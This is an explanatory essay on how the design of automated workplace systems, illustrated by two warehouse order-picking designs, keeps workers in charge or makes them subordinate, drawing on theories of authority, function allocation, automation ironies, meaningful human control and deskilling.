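# Human authority over automated systems at work: designs that keep people in charge and designs that make them subordinate

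## What it means to direct a machine or be directed by one

When software takes over part of a job, the people who remain may direct it, supervise it or take orders from it. Their role depends partly on what the software can do and partly on choices its designers and buyers make, such as whether a worker can refuse an instruction and how long a supervisor has to check one. These choices affect pilots, doctors, drivers and programmers. They also affect people under algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate work, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, names Uber, Amazon and Google as the emblematic cases.

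Suppose an order picker collects the items for customers' orders in a warehouse, and her employer could buy either of two systems.

With the menu design, she returns to the depot and a screen shows three orders with a reason beside each. One is due on the next lorry, another is close by, and the third is light, after several heavy ones. She can pick one, do all three in whatever sequence she likes, or turn them down and ask for others. With the scanner design, a handheld device with no button for refusing shows her one item and its location, and a bar on the display begins to shrink. When she scans the item, the next location appears and the bar starts again.

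Both designs exist in real warehouses. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* describes pickers who choose their next order from a set displayed at the depot. De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on such a system in *Is it good to have a choice?*, and the warehouse decided to keep it. In Ricochet's *Amazon warehouse workers in Canada pushed into dangerous race against time*, a picker describes a blue bar that counts down the time she has to find each item.

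Both designs also have a human in the loop, in the sense that a person takes part in every action before it takes effect, so that phrase doesn't distinguish them. No item leaves its shelf until the picker moves it.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision. Real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

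In their account the gap comes from information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But a boss who knows little about the alternatives will let it stand, for fear of picking something worse, as long as the two people's aims do not diverge too far. In the model, several projects look alike until someone investigates them. The boss learns what they are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each pays more for a higher chance of knowing. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, his favourite goes through, and it brings her αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

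EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority and no formal authority, and these arise with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a supervisor has time to look properly into one software recommendation in ten, and the software always has an informed one ready. Then E is 0.1, e is 1, and the software's choice goes through without an informed check nine times in ten. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a fast automated system easily produces both.

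The model describes two people, so applying it to software takes some care. Software has no career or comfort to pursue, so when its recommendations depart from what the supervisor would want, the cause is an error or the target somebody gave it. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) applies the two terms to AI at work, but links formal authority to the AI's superior information and real authority to the worker's grasp of context. That seems to lose the point of the original model, in which better information gives a person real authority, whether or not that person has formal authority.

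The scanner picker has neither formal nor real authority over what she does next. The menu picker has formal authority, but her real authority depends on the menu. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without holding the final say. If all three orders are always heavy and at the far end of the building, her freedom to choose among them makes no difference. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the extreme case "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence a system, and their examples include a stop button that does not work.

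Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose what to do next, how to do it and how fast. An override is a person's act of rejecting or changing what an automated system decided or recommended. A subordinate design is one in which the system sets a worker's task, method or pace and she cannot in practice change it. Adding a refusal button to the picker's scanner would leave the design subordinate if each press put a mark on her record that she could not risk.

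All of this also applies when people direct other people. Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose her actions, which she does only within an "area of acceptance". A foreman with a clipboard and a stopwatch could run the scanner design, but software makes it easy to run for every item, all day, for everyone in the building.

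### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three positions a person can hold in relation to a robotic weapon, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still cites that report in discussing military AI. The same positions can describe people who work with automated systems. A person in the loop approves each act before it happens. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A person out of the loop does neither.

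The positions are less clearly defined than they sound. Human Rights Watch itself counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the human's supervision was very limited. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* says humans in the loop may give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which are very different powers. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, objects that many people who say "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean.

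That last complaint explains the difference between the two pickers. One loop moves goods and another assigns work. The menu picker is in both, while the scanner picker is only in the loop that moves goods, where her scan confirms that she complied but doesn't approve anything. A shift supervisor who watches the assignments on a screen and can halt them is on the loop, but if they go by too fast to read, he is out of it for most purposes.

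### Four questions to ask of a design

Four questions separate the pickers better than the level of automation, which is a position on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine acting alone. That scale would not separate them well either, because software does most of the planning in both cases.

| Question | Menu design | Scanner design |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The employer | The employer |
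| Who assigns the next task? | The software proposes and the picker decides | The software |
| Who can stop or reverse the system? | The picker, for her own orders; a supervisor, for the whole system | A supervisor, if anyone |
| Who has the information and time to do so? | The picker, who sees reasons and has no countdown | Hardly anyone: the picker sees one item and a countdown, and the supervisor sees too many assignments to check |

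The top row is the same for both. The menu gives the picker a say in her next half hour, but not in how many orders the warehouse promises to ship that day.

Neither picker meets the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) standard for being able to stop the system. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether the job description explicitly mentions the power to override, and whether operators can halt the entire system over a suspected fault without risk of reprisal. It also asks for a maximum workload per shift, which falls under the question about time.

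The software has the due dates and the other pickers' locations, but a picker knows things about herself that the plan may not take into account. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* gives the examples of a short picker whose orders are all on the top shelf and a picker with a fear of heights who must fetch boxes from high up. A right to refuse lets pickers bring that knowledge into the plan without anyone entering it in a database.

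Sterz and colleagues propose a rival list, in which an overseer is effective if she has causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. The first two conditions closely match the questions about stopping the system and about information. But the list describes someone whom an organisation has already placed over a system, so it leaves out who sets the goal and who hands out the tasks, which matter most for the scanner picker. Their condition about intentions does cover an overseer who could intervene but has been given reasons not to, a case the four questions can miss.

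### The worker, the manager and the employer

In these discussions, "the human" can mean the worker whom the system directs, the manager who supervises the system, or the employer who sets its objective. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions (2026)* observes that writing on oversight usually focuses on the operator who uses the system, such as a judge or a recruiter. A warehouse picker with a scanner is an operator too, but the system also makes decisions about her.

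EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case in which workers had formal authority over an algorithm but little real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers were allowed to override the algorithm's categorization, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

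In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but they did not set their own performance targets. According to the EDPS, they could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but the targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, so many employees processed them without proper review.

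A system can also raise one person's authority while lowering another's. If a supervisor used to hand out the orders, the menu design moves some of his authority to the picker. The scanner design may give him a live view of everyone's pace, or it may bypass him and leave him to explain targets he cannot change. Espinal Maya imagines two manufacturers with the same AI tools. At the first, supervisors receive the AI's recommendations and pass instructions down. At the second, frontline operators see the recommendations and can act on them or override them. The second firm is more productive in this example, but the supporting studies measured what happens when workers get an AI tool and did not compare firms that allocate authority differently. Only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's review directly concern decision authority.

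Whether an employer lets a person or an AI decide depends partly on incentives. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models this choice. In the model, the AI's decisions are closer to what the employer wants, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to learn about the options. An employer who needs the person to learn about them is more likely to let the person decide, and will even invest less in making the AI reliable.

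### Why people want human authority, and why some would reduce it

People want human authority for safety, because someone on the spot may catch an error the software misses, and for accountability, because somebody should answer for the result. They also want it for the worker's sake, because a job with no room for judgement offends the worker's dignity, and people who stop making decisions tend to lose the skill (deskilling).

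People who want to reduce human authority over automated systems argue that software decides faster than people and treats similar cases the same way, while a supervisor who hands out the work can save the easy orders for friends. They add that people make errors too, sometimes by overriding a system that was right. Sterz and colleagues concede the irony that the overseers are often the people whose imperfections the system was supposed to overcome.

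The argument from accountability works only if the authority is real, and an employer who asks for a human in the loop may want somebody to check the system or only somebody to sign off. In the experiment in *Don't blame me (2026)*, participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how overseers saw their own part, and other people may still blame them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control and that the person can end up as the scapegoat.

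### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

The popular labels "centaur" and "reverse centaur" partly overlap with the distinction between directing a machine and being directed by one. The writer Cory Doctorow used both in Pluralistic's *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021). A centaur is a person and a machine that together do more than either could alone, such as a chess grandmaster paired with software. In a reverse centaur, the machine uses the person for support, as in Doctorow's example of the Amazon warehouse. His 2026 book extends the term to programmers. The publisher's description, in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), mentions a programmer who must review impossible amounts of AI-produced code.

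Researchers have also taken up the labels. *UpBench (2025)*, a paper on testing AI agents with real freelance jobs, reports Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for "centaur evaluations", which would score people and AI systems working together. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* adopts the term but rejects Doctorow's dismissal of the risks from superintelligent AI.

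The labels combine several of the four questions. In Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*, Doctorow's own example of being a centaur is a car that warns him when he drifts out of his lane, a feature he can switch off whenever he likes. That is a test of who can stop the system. His 2021 essay relies more on whom the system serves, which is a question about the goal. The menu picker would pass the test about stopping, at least for her own orders, while working towards a target she had no part in setting.

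## Theories of which decisions people should keep

In the menu design, the software works out which orders are urgent or nearby, and the picker chooses among them. The designers could have divided the work differently. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding, at the design stage, which functions go to people and which to machines. The oldest formal rule for this gives each function to whichever does it better.

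### The Fitts list

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what people and machines should each do in future air traffic control. They answered with eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and with great force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

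Fitts and his co-authors had practical reasons to care about such differences. Fitts had studied the Berlin Airlift, in which pilots took off three or four minutes apart but could not keep that spacing on the way to the city. Nearly everyone involved thought the uneven spacing limited traffic more than radar control at the airports did.

By this rule, the warehouse software should compute the route, and the picker should decide what to do about a crushed box. But if being better at a decision is the only reason for a person to keep it, she loses it once a program becomes better than she is. The report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and computers have since overtaken people at several things in the human column, including some kinds of pattern recognition.

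In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan found a deeper problem with Fitts's list. Comparing people with machines tends to favour the machine, even if every line of the list is accurate. To compare them at some function, an engineer has to describe the function in terms that apply to both, and an engineer who can do that precisely can probably build a machine for it. By 1962 Fitts had noticed the same difficulty and regarded his list as somewhat misleading.

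Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and trace to Fitts a tradition of treating people as unreliable machine parts. Some of their evidence is weak. They quote as Fitts's own a complaint that engineers had perfected tools but hardly tried to improve the worker, which actually comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. The foreword to the 1951 report quotes the complaint, then welcomes the opposite principle, that machines should fit people. The report also advised against assuming that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and it recommended giving them active roles. Engineers who used the list without the rest of the report missed this advice.

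### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list gives each function wholly to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance, described ten ways of sharing one. The scale is best known in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it:

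| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
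| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale replaced a yes-or-no question with a choice among degrees, but it gives no reason to prefer one degree to another. It also places a supervisor with two seconds to veto and a supervisor with two hours at the same level, level 6, although the second has more real authority.

The menu picker is at level 3, since the software narrows her choice to three orders. The scanner picker is harder to place because the computer decides and she acts, whereas at the high levels the computer does both.

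Parasuraman and his co-authors supplied what was missing by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. Applied to the two pickers, the model gives this:

| Stage | Scanner design | Menu design |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information: where items and pickers are | Highly automated | Highly automated |
| Analysing it: which orders will be late, which are near | Highly automated | Highly automated |
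| Deciding: which order comes next | Highly automated; the picker cannot refuse | Level 3; the picker chooses |
| Acting: walking, reaching, lifting | Barely automated | Barely automated |

The designs differ in one row, and a single automation level for the whole job would mostly hide that difference. For example, a pilot who sets a new altitude on the autopilot makes the decision and leaves the machine to carry it out, whereas the scanner picker carries out the machine's decisions. Both tasks might average out to "half automated", even though only the pilot is giving the machine orders.

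In this model, designers choose a level of automation for each stage separately. They first ask how a proposed level would affect people's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes would do. Parasuraman and colleagues were readier to accept high automation in gathering and analysing information than in deciding, at least where a wrong decision is dangerous. High automation of decisions may well be acceptable in the scanner design, because sending a picker to the wrong aisle seldom hurts anyone. Parasuraman and colleagues did not design the model to count the picker's loss of choice as a harm in itself.

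Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models of human information processing like this one may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. People at work don't simply look, then analyse, then decide. A picker who walks past a blocked aisle learns about it by acting, and software that chooses her route may also deprive her of that information.

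### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a sensible division of work between people and machines can leave the person with a job nobody could do well. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued this in *Ironies of Automation* for chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect.

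1. Designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
2. Most of what remains is watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An expert who has spent his time watching may have become a novice again.
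4. Taking over also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to step in suddenly has only minimal information.
5. The automation usually fails when conditions are abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when he has less.
6. Watching is no easier than taking over. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
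7. The employer put in the computer because it decides better than the operator. It is faster and weighs more factors, so he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, with the same judgement that the computer was supposed to improve on.

She concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also described the operator's job as "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

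She therefore recommends that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, rather than mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down.

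The last remedy also shows where her argument is weaker. It is strongest for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop while the crew works out what is wrong. A warehouse can stop for ten minutes, and nobody's life depends on how quickly a picker responds to a dead scanner. The claim that nobody can check a better decision-maker also has exceptions, because results are sometimes much easier to check than to produce. A picker may be unable to compute the best sequence for forty orders and still see at once that the third one requires a ladder she doesn't have.

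Bainbridge made a remark that closely fits the scanner design: she thought it inappropriate for a computer to give a person instructions that the person merely converts into movements, because the computer could activate a more reliable device instead. Her reasoning assumes that such a device exists at an acceptable price. Where workers still cost less than robots, an employer has a commercial reason to create the job she thought made no sense. The worker also gets no practice in using intelligence, a problem she warned of in people who follow a computer's advice.

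Later authors have mostly found that the ironies persist. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the old ironies remained. It also found new ones in cloud computing, where cheap capacity lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the argument to designers who work with AI and adds that smooth automation can hide an operator's weaknesses. Both papers rely on arguments and cases, while separate studies have measured skill before and after automation.

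### Automation changes the work that remains

With the Fitts list, the ten levels and the four stages, a designer divides a job into pieces and assigns some of them to a machine. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation also changes the work left to people and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what misses its main effects. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the "abracadabra" in Dekker and Woods's title is meant to mock the impression that a designer could conjure up a working system from a list of levels.

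Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from earlier research, in which a hospital introduced a new computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time. A list of functions would have included the monitoring that the machine took over but left out the new work of setting it up.

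Something similar could happen to the picker. Suppose the scanner takes over only the choice of the next item. She can't see the whole order, so she can no longer plan to put heavy items at the bottom of the cart, and she has to repack it halfway round. Nobody assigned her the repacking, and it may appear in the records as slowness.

This criticism seems right about careless use of the lists, but it is less fair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who wrote themselves that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?" That is useful advice for improving a cockpit, but it doesn't settle whether a warehouse scanner should have a refusal button. Somebody still has to allocate that decision, though in light of Dekker and Woods's criticism, a designer ought to judge the allocation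 by watching the whole job that results from it.

### Starting from responsibility

In the 1990s, Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA, started instead from the premise that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight. He reasoned that the pilot must therefore be in command, which requires being involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. For the pilot to monitor it, the automation has to behave predictably. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, since people fail too, and he wanted each to have information about the other's intended actions. He called the approach human-centred automation.

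On this view, people keep the decisions they are accountable for, along with the information and involvement those decisions require. They do not lose a decision just because a machine gets better at making it, which avoids the main problem with the Fitts list. Aircraft makers have still disagreed about how much authority a pilot should have when software classifies a manoeuvre as dangerous.

Billings's principles depend on how responsibility has already been assigned. Law and custom make a captain responsible for a flight, but a warehouse picker is not responsible for getting the lorry out on time. In a warehouse, Billings's reasoning would therefore give command to the shift supervisor and might leave the picker following a scanner's instructions. Some faults also develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, which is too fast for a person to take command. Bainbridge held that the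 response to these faults must be automatic, and that if nobody can make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in work published in 2020 that good design can combine high automation with high human control. He put the two on separate axes, rejecting the assumption behind the ten levels that every step towards automation reduces human control. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the person frames the picture, decides when to take it and can change the settings. An airbag has high automation and little human control, and a bicycle is the other way round.

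The camera works because its automation and its owner mostly decide different things. A person and an automated system can still conflict over a single decision at a single moment. If the pilot pulls the nose up and the software pushes it down, only one of them can prevail, even if automation and human control are treated as separate dimensions. Shneiderman's point holds for a job made up of many decisions, where it is valuable because it rebuts the claim that efficiency requires the scanner. The menu design automates the search through hundreds of orders just as fully as the scanner does, but leaves the choice to the picker.

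### Meaningful human control

Billings and Shneiderman both assume a person is at the controls. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what human control could mean when nobody is at the controls. They were writing about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, in a debate where many people demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. They proposed two conditions for such control.

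The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. If a car's designers have reason to protect pedestrians, the car meets the condition only if it slows down when pedestrians are nearby and would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. The tracing condition requires that it be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

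Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A train that brakes automatically may meet both, so automation need not put a system beyond human control. Human approval does not ensure control either, since an official who approves a stream of decisions he does not understand meets neither condition.

The weakness of meaningful human control as a theory is that it doesn't settle whose reasons count. A scanner system could track the operations manager's reasons perfectly and trace back to a manager who understands it and answers for it. The system would then meet the theory's two conditions, even though the picker had no control at all. Her reasons, such as strain or fear of heights, are arguably morally relevant too, but someone would still have to decide how much they weigh against the dispatch schedule, and the conditions don't settle that. Both conditions can also be met to different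 degrees, with no agreed point at which control becomes meaningful.

### The supervisor who is usually uninformed

Tracing leads to a person with understanding, and understanding takes time. Aghion and Tirole's economic model is useful here because it puts a value on authority that its holder rarely has the information to use. As before, E is the chance that the boss is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her.

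Suppose she gives her formal authority away, so that an informed subordinate gets his way even when she knows better. If both go on investigating as before, her expected loss is

Ee(1 − α)B

The right to overrule matters only when both are informed and they disagree.

For the supervisor who can properly investigate one software recommendation in ten, E is 0.1 and e is 1. If α is 0.8 (all these numbers are illustrative), her right to overrule is worth 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 × B, or 2% of what her own best choice would bring. If she could investigate half the recommendations, it would be worth 10%. An employer who wants her authority to matter should therefore spend money on her time and information before adding another approval button.

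The model also gives reasons for delegating authority, and these apply differently to people and software. A human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to find things out. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to give a boss more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because overload stops her from interfering and so encourages their initiative. Software doesn't need this encouragement, so overloading the person who supervises it reduces control without increasing initiative.

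The argument about initiative does apply to the picker. She has much more reason to learn which aisles clog up at noon if her choice of order stands than if software will overrule it. The model also predicts that subordinates whose interests differ sharply from the boss's will withhold information that the boss can use against them. A picker who has found a quicker way round the building may say nothing if she expects the time saved to be built into next month's target.

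An uninformed supervisor can still do more than rubber-stamp decisions. If a subordinate can supply evidence that the supervisor can verify, the supervisor can withhold approval until that evidence rules out the worst options. For example, a warehouse supervisor could require every plan to include a check that no picker's load exceeds a limit, and could read that check in seconds without understanding the plan. A supervisor can also let decisions go ahead and reverse only those that turn out badly enough to justify reversing them. This resembles having a person on the loop, and it works only if the damage can be undone.

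The basic version of the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, which makes uninformed approval acceptable. That assumption often fails. Giving a patient the wrong drug, for example, is worse than doing nothing, so a doctor who has had no time to check a recommendation should decline to approve it, and the overload is itself the fault to fix. The model also measures success mainly by the boss's payoff, and includes the subordinate's interests through their effect on what he will accept and how hard he will work.

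### When a veto reduces errors

A supervisor who looks at every recommendation and can override it may still make decisions worse. The arithmetic below illustrates this with invented rates.

Let the system err at rate e, which from here on means an error rate and no longer the subordinate's chance of being informed. Let the person catch and correct a share d of the errors, and let her wrongly override a share f of the outputs that were correct. The errors she misses amount to e(1 − d), and those she introduces amount to (1 − e)f. The final error rate is

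e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

so the veto reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. Here is the same person, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, checking 1,000 outputs from each of two systems:

| | System errs 10% of the time | System errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before she checks | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Errors at the end | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

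She is equally competent with both systems, but she reduces the worse one's errors and nearly triples the better one's, because the better system has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. Her review reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above f/(d + f), here about 7.7%. To reduce the 2% system's errors while catching the same share of them, she would have to wrongly override less than about 1.2% of its correct outputs.

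This is a good argument against asking people to second-guess every decision, but a weaker one against vetoes in general. A picker who overrides the software only when she can see something it cannot, such as a spill in the aisle, may have a very low f. The rates are also linked. If Bainbridge is right about attention, d will fall as the system improves and its supervisor has fewer errors to find. Experiments on people who supervise automation have measured some of these rates.

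The sum also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does K times as much harm as a needless override, the veto reduces total harm whenever edK exceeds (1 − e)f. For the 2% system, this means K must be above about 4. Delaying a correct drug dose for ten minutes to check it may do almost no harm, while letting a wrong one through may kill the patient, so a hospital could reasonably accept more errors in total to have fewer fatal ones.

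Comparing error rates also leaves out accountability and learning. A patient or a dismissed worker may want a person who can hear an objection and answer for the result, even if that person is wrong a little more often than the software. Overrides can show designers where the system fails, and making them keeps the supervisor in practice. An employer who abolishes the veto to reduce this year's errors may therefore have nobody able to step in when conditions arise that the software was never built for.

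The calculation also requires a correct answer, which somebody has to define. In a warehouse, the employer usually defines it as the assignment that gets the orders out soonest. By that standard, a picker who turns down a top-shelf order because of a fear of heights has overridden a correct assignment.

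## Theories of skill and discretion at work

A picker who knows where everything is and which aisles get crowded at noon is hard to replace. In the scanner design she no longer needs that knowledge, and a newcomer can soon do the job about as well. Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have long argued about when new machinery has this effect on a job, and what designers could do instead.

### The deskilling thesis

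The American engineer Frederick Taylor, who worked in machine shops in the late nineteenth century, thought machinists had too much control over their work. They deliberately held back their output, partly because they feared that managers would cut the rate per piece if they produced too much. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), Taylor wanted managers to learn the machinists' methods and write them down. A planning office would then prescribe the details of each task, and machinists would follow its instructions.

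Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that capitalist employers generally separate planning from doing in this way, in offices as well as factories, because it makes labour cheaper and easier to control. This is the deskilling thesis. Braverman wrote long before warehouses had task-allocation software, but his argument extends to it in five steps:

1. The employer records what workers know. Scanners log where each item is and how long each walk takes.
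2. Software uses the records to plan everyone's work centrally.
3. Workers get narrow instructions. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, describe scanners that show a picker only the next item and tell a packer which size of box to use.
4. Training gets shorter, because a newcomer only has to follow the instructions.
5. Workers become easier to replace, so they have less power to bargain over pay and pace.

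Some warehouses go further and store goods wherever there is space, so even an experienced picker cannot know where a product is without the software. An employer can also stop partway, as in the menu design, which also relies on recorded data and central planning but doesn't narrow the picker's instructions to a single item.

Critics object that automation often raises skill. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) studies computerised machine tools, which spread through American metalworking from the 1970s. In the industries most exposed to them, college graduates gained more jobs than less-educated workers lost, so total employment rose. Union jobs increased while non-union jobs declined.

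These figures show who worked in an industry, but not what their jobs involved. A factory that hires programmers and simplifies the machinist's job fits Braverman's account, even though its workforce becomes better educated. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, argues that the usual comparison between white-collar and production workers has hidden substantial deskilling among production workers since the 1950s. Boustan and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. One study found machine shops replacing machinists with unskilled machine tenders, while another found managers expecting more skill from new operators.

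Some of the disagreement is about what skill means. *Deciphering Prometheus* distinguishes the complexity of the work from the worker's autonomy and control. Software can change one without changing the other. A picker who must learn to clear jams in three kinds of conveyor has a more complex job than before, even if she still can't refuse an assignment.

Workers' discretion depends on managers' choices as well as on machines. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) used a national survey of production managers to find out which plants let blue-collar workers program their machines. Technology and the product market did not by themselves determine which plants did, and small plants in small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program. These findings might not have surprised Braverman, who, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's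 Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial jobs.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Noble's history of machine tools, which cut metal into parts, describes the best-known case of managers choosing between a design that relied on the worker's skill and one that did not. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few other firms developed "record-playback". A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and the machine then played back the tape to make identical parts. The alternative was numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for the US Air Force and demonstrated in 1952. A programmer in an office translated a drawing of the part into coded instructions, so no machinist had to make the part first.

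Record-playback could still take some work away from machinists. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, used it in his novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers record a master machinist and no longer need him. But a shop that kept getting new orders still needed a skilled person to make the first example of each part. Potential buyers saw this as a defect. "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do," one told General Electric. An engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback let the machinist control speeds and output, while numerical control gave management that power.

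Noble acknowledges that buyers had other reasons too. Record-playback could not produce the most complex shapes the Air Force wanted, and buyers expected numerical control to save more on templates and fixtures. The Air Force also spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control. The case shows that there was a workable design that relied on the machinist's skill, and that some managers disliked it for that reason. We can't tell from it whether record-playback would have won on cost in an open market, because it never had a real chance to compete in one.

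Numerical control did not deskill machinists as much as managers had hoped. Drills wander, tools wear down and castings spring out of shape, so someone who understood metal had to keep adjusting the machine. Many firms put unskilled people on the new machines and soon had to upgrade the job. Operators also kept control of the pace, often by turning the speed dial down to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, which also stopped operators from making the adjustments that saved parts. Deskilling fell short because nobody could follow the instructions blindly. Warehouse pickers are less likely to have that protection, since an instruction like "take this item from that shelf" usually works.

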